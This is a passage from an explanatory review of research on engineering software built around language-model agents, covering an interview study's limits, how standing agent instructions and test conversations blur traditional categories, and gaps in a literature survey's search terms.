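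This theory seems plausible. The last 11 interviews added nothing new to it, and six participants read it and recognised their own experience in it. But the researchers relied on what participants told them and recruited many of them through personal contacts. All 36 participants worked in Europe, Canada or the United States, and a third had no more than three years' experience. The study also doesn't test whether the way these teams work produces better agents.

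The older categories are still useful. Cannavale and colleagues based their interview questions on the traditional requirements stages of scoping, analysis and validation. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that language models had brought new practices such as prompt engineering (writing instructions for a model) into software engineering research, while practices for preparing data and evaluating models had changed little. Their findings concern researchers who use AI as a tool and may not apply to companies that build products with it.

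The boundaries between categories are less clear for agents. A team's standing instructions to an agent describe what it should do and, like code, help produce its behaviour. A reviewer could reasonably file a study of them under requirements, construction or configuration management. A collection of test conversations can also be both a test and the most exact statement of what the team wants. Researchers could still sort such studies with the survey's scheme if they allowed several labels for each, but the totals for individual areas would mean less.

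Extending the survey's search to 2026 would not be enough to cover this work. Hamdani and colleagues searched up to January 2026 using terms such as "AI-based software" and "machine learning software", but no terms for language models or agents. They found one proposal to use language-model agents for quality assurance, but their database search could easily have missed a study that describes its subject only as an "LLM agent".
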